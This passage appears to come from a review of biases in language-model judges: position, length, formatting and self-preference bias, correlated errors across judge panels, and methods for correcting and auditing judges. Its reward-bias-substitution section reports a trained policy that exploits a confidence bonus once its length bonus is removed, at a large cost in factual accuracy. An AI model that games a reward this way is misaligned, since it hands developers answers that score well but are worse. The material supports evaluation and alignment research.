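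| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −7.5 | 0.0 | −7.0 |

Soumik made 20 such comparisons on MT-Bench, and at the usual 5% level about one in 20 looks significant by chance. He therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The combined strategy's gains for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant after the correction. Claude's gain from reasoning alone remained significant in a regression but not in a simpler paired test. With 400 pairs, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 4 or 5 points, so it is unclear whether the smaller gains are real.

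Much of the loss on LLMBar comes from the scoring. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, a single call would be right about half the time, but a tie always counts as wrong because the benchmark has no ties. Giving half a point for these ties should remove most of the loss. On MT-Bench, by contrast, adding ties can raise agreement even if the judge has become no better at telling good answers from bad, because people called 24% of pairs a tie and most judges with a plain prompt called only 3 or 4%.

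A cheap judge with a good procedure can match an expensive one. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined strategy agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs for about $0.001 each, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 69.5% for about $0.015.

None of the strategies removed the preference for markdown. Reasoning lowered it from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the combined strategy left both about where they started. The combined strategy also made four of the five judges more favourable to longer answers. GPT-4o's score, for example, rose from −0.04 to +0.28, though these scores come from only 50 pairs. Soumik recommends stripping or standardising the formatting before judging. That should work well when formatting is irrelevant, but it also hides formatting that helps readers.

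Telling a judge to avoid a bias has little effect. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) added such warnings to the prompt of Llama-3.1-70B, and its results on tests of length, order, claimed majorities and tone changed by −0.5 to +2.4 points.

### Why nine judges can count as two

A majority vote should cancel many errors if different judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people.

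For each judge, Kohli marked every item 1 if the judge disagreed with the human majority and 0 if it agreed. He then calculated the correlation between these marks for every pair of judges. If n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation, then

Effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics. It gives the number of independent votes whose average would be as precise as the average of the n correlated ones. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if their errors are identical (ρ = 1). On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, ρ was 0.44, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.3.

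| Task | ρ | Effective votes | Panel correct (%) | Best single judge (%) | Panel if errors were independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| Likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| Answer pairs (RewardBench) | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

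Comparing the panel with the best judge is somewhat unfair to the panel, because a developer needs correct labels to know which judge is best. On the main task, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel still beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 percentage points.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helps. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family (about 0.44) than between families (0.39), and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. Weighting votes by each judge's accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation. Step-by-step reasoning helped individual judges in Soumik's tests, but on the main task it raised the error correlation (ρ) to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

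Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous items, which are hard for people and models alike, rather than from how the models were built. But ambiguity cannot explain all of it, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4 and 6 effective votes.

A panel can therefore dilute only the biases that its members don't share. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were biased against an emotional tone, so a vote among them would keep that bias. A panel works better against self-preference. If every model in a ranking is also a judge on the panel, and all favour their own answers equally, each answer gains as much from its own author as it loses from the other judges, and the bias cancels. In the medical study, however, self-preference ranged from 0.32 to 2.94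 places, so some of the bias would remain. Shared errors also limit juries used as a training reward, as the previous section described.

### Adjusting verdicts towards a consensus

Arena's style control and the correction for attractive faces both adjust results after the judging. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts results afterwards, but without human labels, using the judges' average ranking as a target.

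They start from Elo ratings. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is normally fixed at 32. A win between two equally rated models moves the winner up by 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 16 points. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and can replace the 1 with a softer value. If it chose K = 10 and counted the win as 0.6, the winner would gain only 1 point. The network compares both answers with the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can discount a win that may reflect self-preference.

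On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between ten judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the average of the ten judges' original ratings had a correlation of 0.89. A developer who has already run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings. UDA makes more sense for correcting one judge without running the other nine each time. All these correlations are imprecise because only ten models were ranked.

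Agreement between judges was a poor guide to accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the judge's own answer from the network, the judges' ratings agreed slightly more with each other, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction. Zhang and colleagues also warn that UDA may reinforce a bias that most judges share.

### A second model that looks for bias

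Yang and colleagues leave the judge unchanged and add another model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It receives the question, the answers, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and definitions of four biases. It then writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict is biased. If so, the judge receives the analysis and judges again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

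The researchers trained detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on about 1,670 analyses by a larger model. The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the average accuracy of eight judges by 37 points on the length test, 10 on claimed majorities and 8.5 on tone. For position bias, it raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders by 7 points. Each example took about 1.5 seconds and cost roughly a quarter of a cent.

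The length result needs caution because a detector could have learned that the short answer is always right. In that test, the right answer to a mathematics problem was a bare number of about two tokens, and the wrong one was a weak model's paragraph of reasoning, averaging about 139 tokens. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a set in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only on yes-or-no labels got every case wrong, while the one trained on written analyses still performed well. Even so, part of the gain may come from having a second model work through the problem, which would help even an unbiased judge.

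Gains were smaller on two outside benchmarks, LLMBar and JudgeBench. The 8-billion-parameter detector added only 1 or 2 points on average, and the 14-billion-parameter version added between 5 and 11. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often kept a verdict that the detector had flagged. When GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept a flagged verdict, it was especially likely to be wrong.

### Training a judge to ignore cues

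Developers who can retrain the judge can train it on examples in which a bad answer has a feature that judges tend to favor. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the paper that introduced JudgeBiasBench, does this with GPT-4o answers that contain subtle errors but have a chosen feature, such as attractive formatting. A check removed the 11.9% of examples in which GPT-4o's answer might have been the better one.

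A judge that writes out its verdict starts by learning from a few reasoned examples, then trains with GRPO, earning 1 point for each correct verdict. A judge that only returns a number learns to score the good answer above both the ordinary bad answer and the tempting one. The table compares the results with ordinary training, which lacks the tempting examples. That is the only difference for written verdicts, but for scores the ordinary training also uses a simpler objective, which only trains the judge to score the good answer above one bad answer by a set margin. "Verdicts lost" is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when the benchmark adds a biasing feature.

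| Judge | Verdicts lost (%) | Accuracy without the feature (%) | Accuracy with the feature (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | 20.7 → 10.8 | 73.1 → 72.1 | 64.9 → 77.4 | 53.4 → 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | 33.3 → 12.2 | 77.0 → 75.5 | 56.9 → 80.5 | 60.9 → 58.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | 31.2 → 9.3 | 79.8 → 77.2 | 60.0 → 83.7 | 60.6 → 56.6 |

Sensitivity to the features fell by about half or more, while accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests judges on difficult questions, fell by 3 to 4 points. Results on three other benchmarks changed little. The new objective explains little of the improvement in scores, because Qwen2.5-7B still lost 30.4% of its correct verdicts when trained with that objective but without the tempting examples. Increasing the tempting examples from a quarter as many as the ordinary ones to an equal number did not make the written-verdict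 judge more robust, and its accuracy on another benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

The retrained judges may have learned to penalize the features instead of ignoring them, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss. A judge that ignored the features would be about equally accurate with and without them, but the two middle columns show that all three retrained judges were between 5.0 and 6.5 points more accurate with them. For most of the biases, both the training and the benchmark put the feature on the worse answer, so penalizing it would raise accuracy there but lower it when the better answer has the feature. Testing the features on the better answers would show whether this happens.

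*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trains models by reinforcement learning on balanced data, so that following a cue earns no reward on average. Suppose a judge can recognise the right answer 70% of the time. If a claimed majority always backs the wrong answer in training, the judge will learn to oppose the majority, which scores 100%. If the majority is right half the time, following it and opposing it both score 50%, so the judge does best by assessing the answers, which scores 70%. The paper reports that this method is at least as robust as one that needs labels for which examples contain a bias.

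### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward can also make the policy worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy that can no longer earn reward from one irrelevant feature may exploit another.

Suppose a reward model gives 2 undeserved points to long answers and 1 to confident ones. Expressing doubt takes words, so cautious answers tend to be longer. A long, cautious answer gets 2 points and a short, confident one gets 1, so training favours the long answer. If the developer removes the bonus for length, the scores become 0 and 1, and training favours the confident answer, although the bonus for confidence hasn't changed.

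Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracting a penalty for length from the reward:

Adjusted reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

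It is less clear from the experiment how the damage happened. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and a model pushed to be brief may be less accurate simply because it writes less before settling on an answer. The result shows that a successful correction for length can do harm, but a shift towards confidence may explain only part of that harm.

Developers can easily miss such harm because they usually test a correction on a fixed set of answers. The trained policy writes different answers, on which the reward may behave differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four cases that differ only in the starting model. The reward, correction and test answers are the same, yet the outcome ranges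 from real improvement to harm.

They also rechecked a published correction that subtracts the estimated effect of length from the scores of five reward models. Across all answers in one benchmark, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same question, four of the five corrected models favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the correlation within each question is the one that matters in training.

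A survey of 30 published corrections found none with enough evidence to rule out that reducing one irrelevant feature had increased others. Twelve of the papers reported better answers from the policy but did not check for such increases.

### What to check before trusting a judge

Google issued guidance on auditing language model judges in October 2026, summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The guidance recommends repeating prompts, comparing the judge with human experts, scoring each criterion separately and using at least two models. Planting cues that might sway the judge would also test for bias directly.

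Developers can repeat the same prompt to measure how often the verdict changes by chance, which they need to know to calculate how many changes exceed that rate. Google suggests that large swings in the score may also mean the rubric is ambiguous. Stable verdicts alone do not rule out bias.

**Plant each cue on both answers.** The developer can then average how much the cue changes the share of comparisons won by the answer that has it:

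Preference for the cue = ½ (change when the better answer has it + change when the worse answer has it)

When GPT-6.1 Sol was the judge, adding an invented citation to the better answer cut that answer's win rate from 59% to 27%, and adding one to the worse answer cut its win rate from 41% to 6%. The preference for the citation is the average of the two changes, ½ (−32 − 35) = −33.5 points. Average accuracy would have hidden this penalty because accuracy hardly changed. The sample also has to be large enough. If 10% of verdicts change, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points with 100 pairs and ±3 with 400.

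**Compare the judge with people, and correct for chance.** Suppose experts accept 90 of 100 answers and the judge accepts all 100. They agree 90% of the time, but the judge has found none of the bad answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A judge that accepts everything would agree with these experts 90% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. Norman and colleagues (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that plain agreement on MT-Bench was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa. The experts should assess only what the judge is meant to assess, since people can share a judge's bias toward formatting or cheerful prose.

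A second judge is useful mainly when it disagrees with the first. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between judges, which makes two judges equivalent to 2 / 1.391 ≈ 1.4 independent votes. Even when all nine of his judges gave the same label on the main task, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

If the verdicts will serve as a training reward, the developer also needs to check the answers the policy writes during training. For this check, Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing a short training run, or picking the highest-scoring of several answers, with at least two different starting models. The developer should measure the answers' true quality, length, expressed confidence and tendency to agree with the user, with and without the correction.
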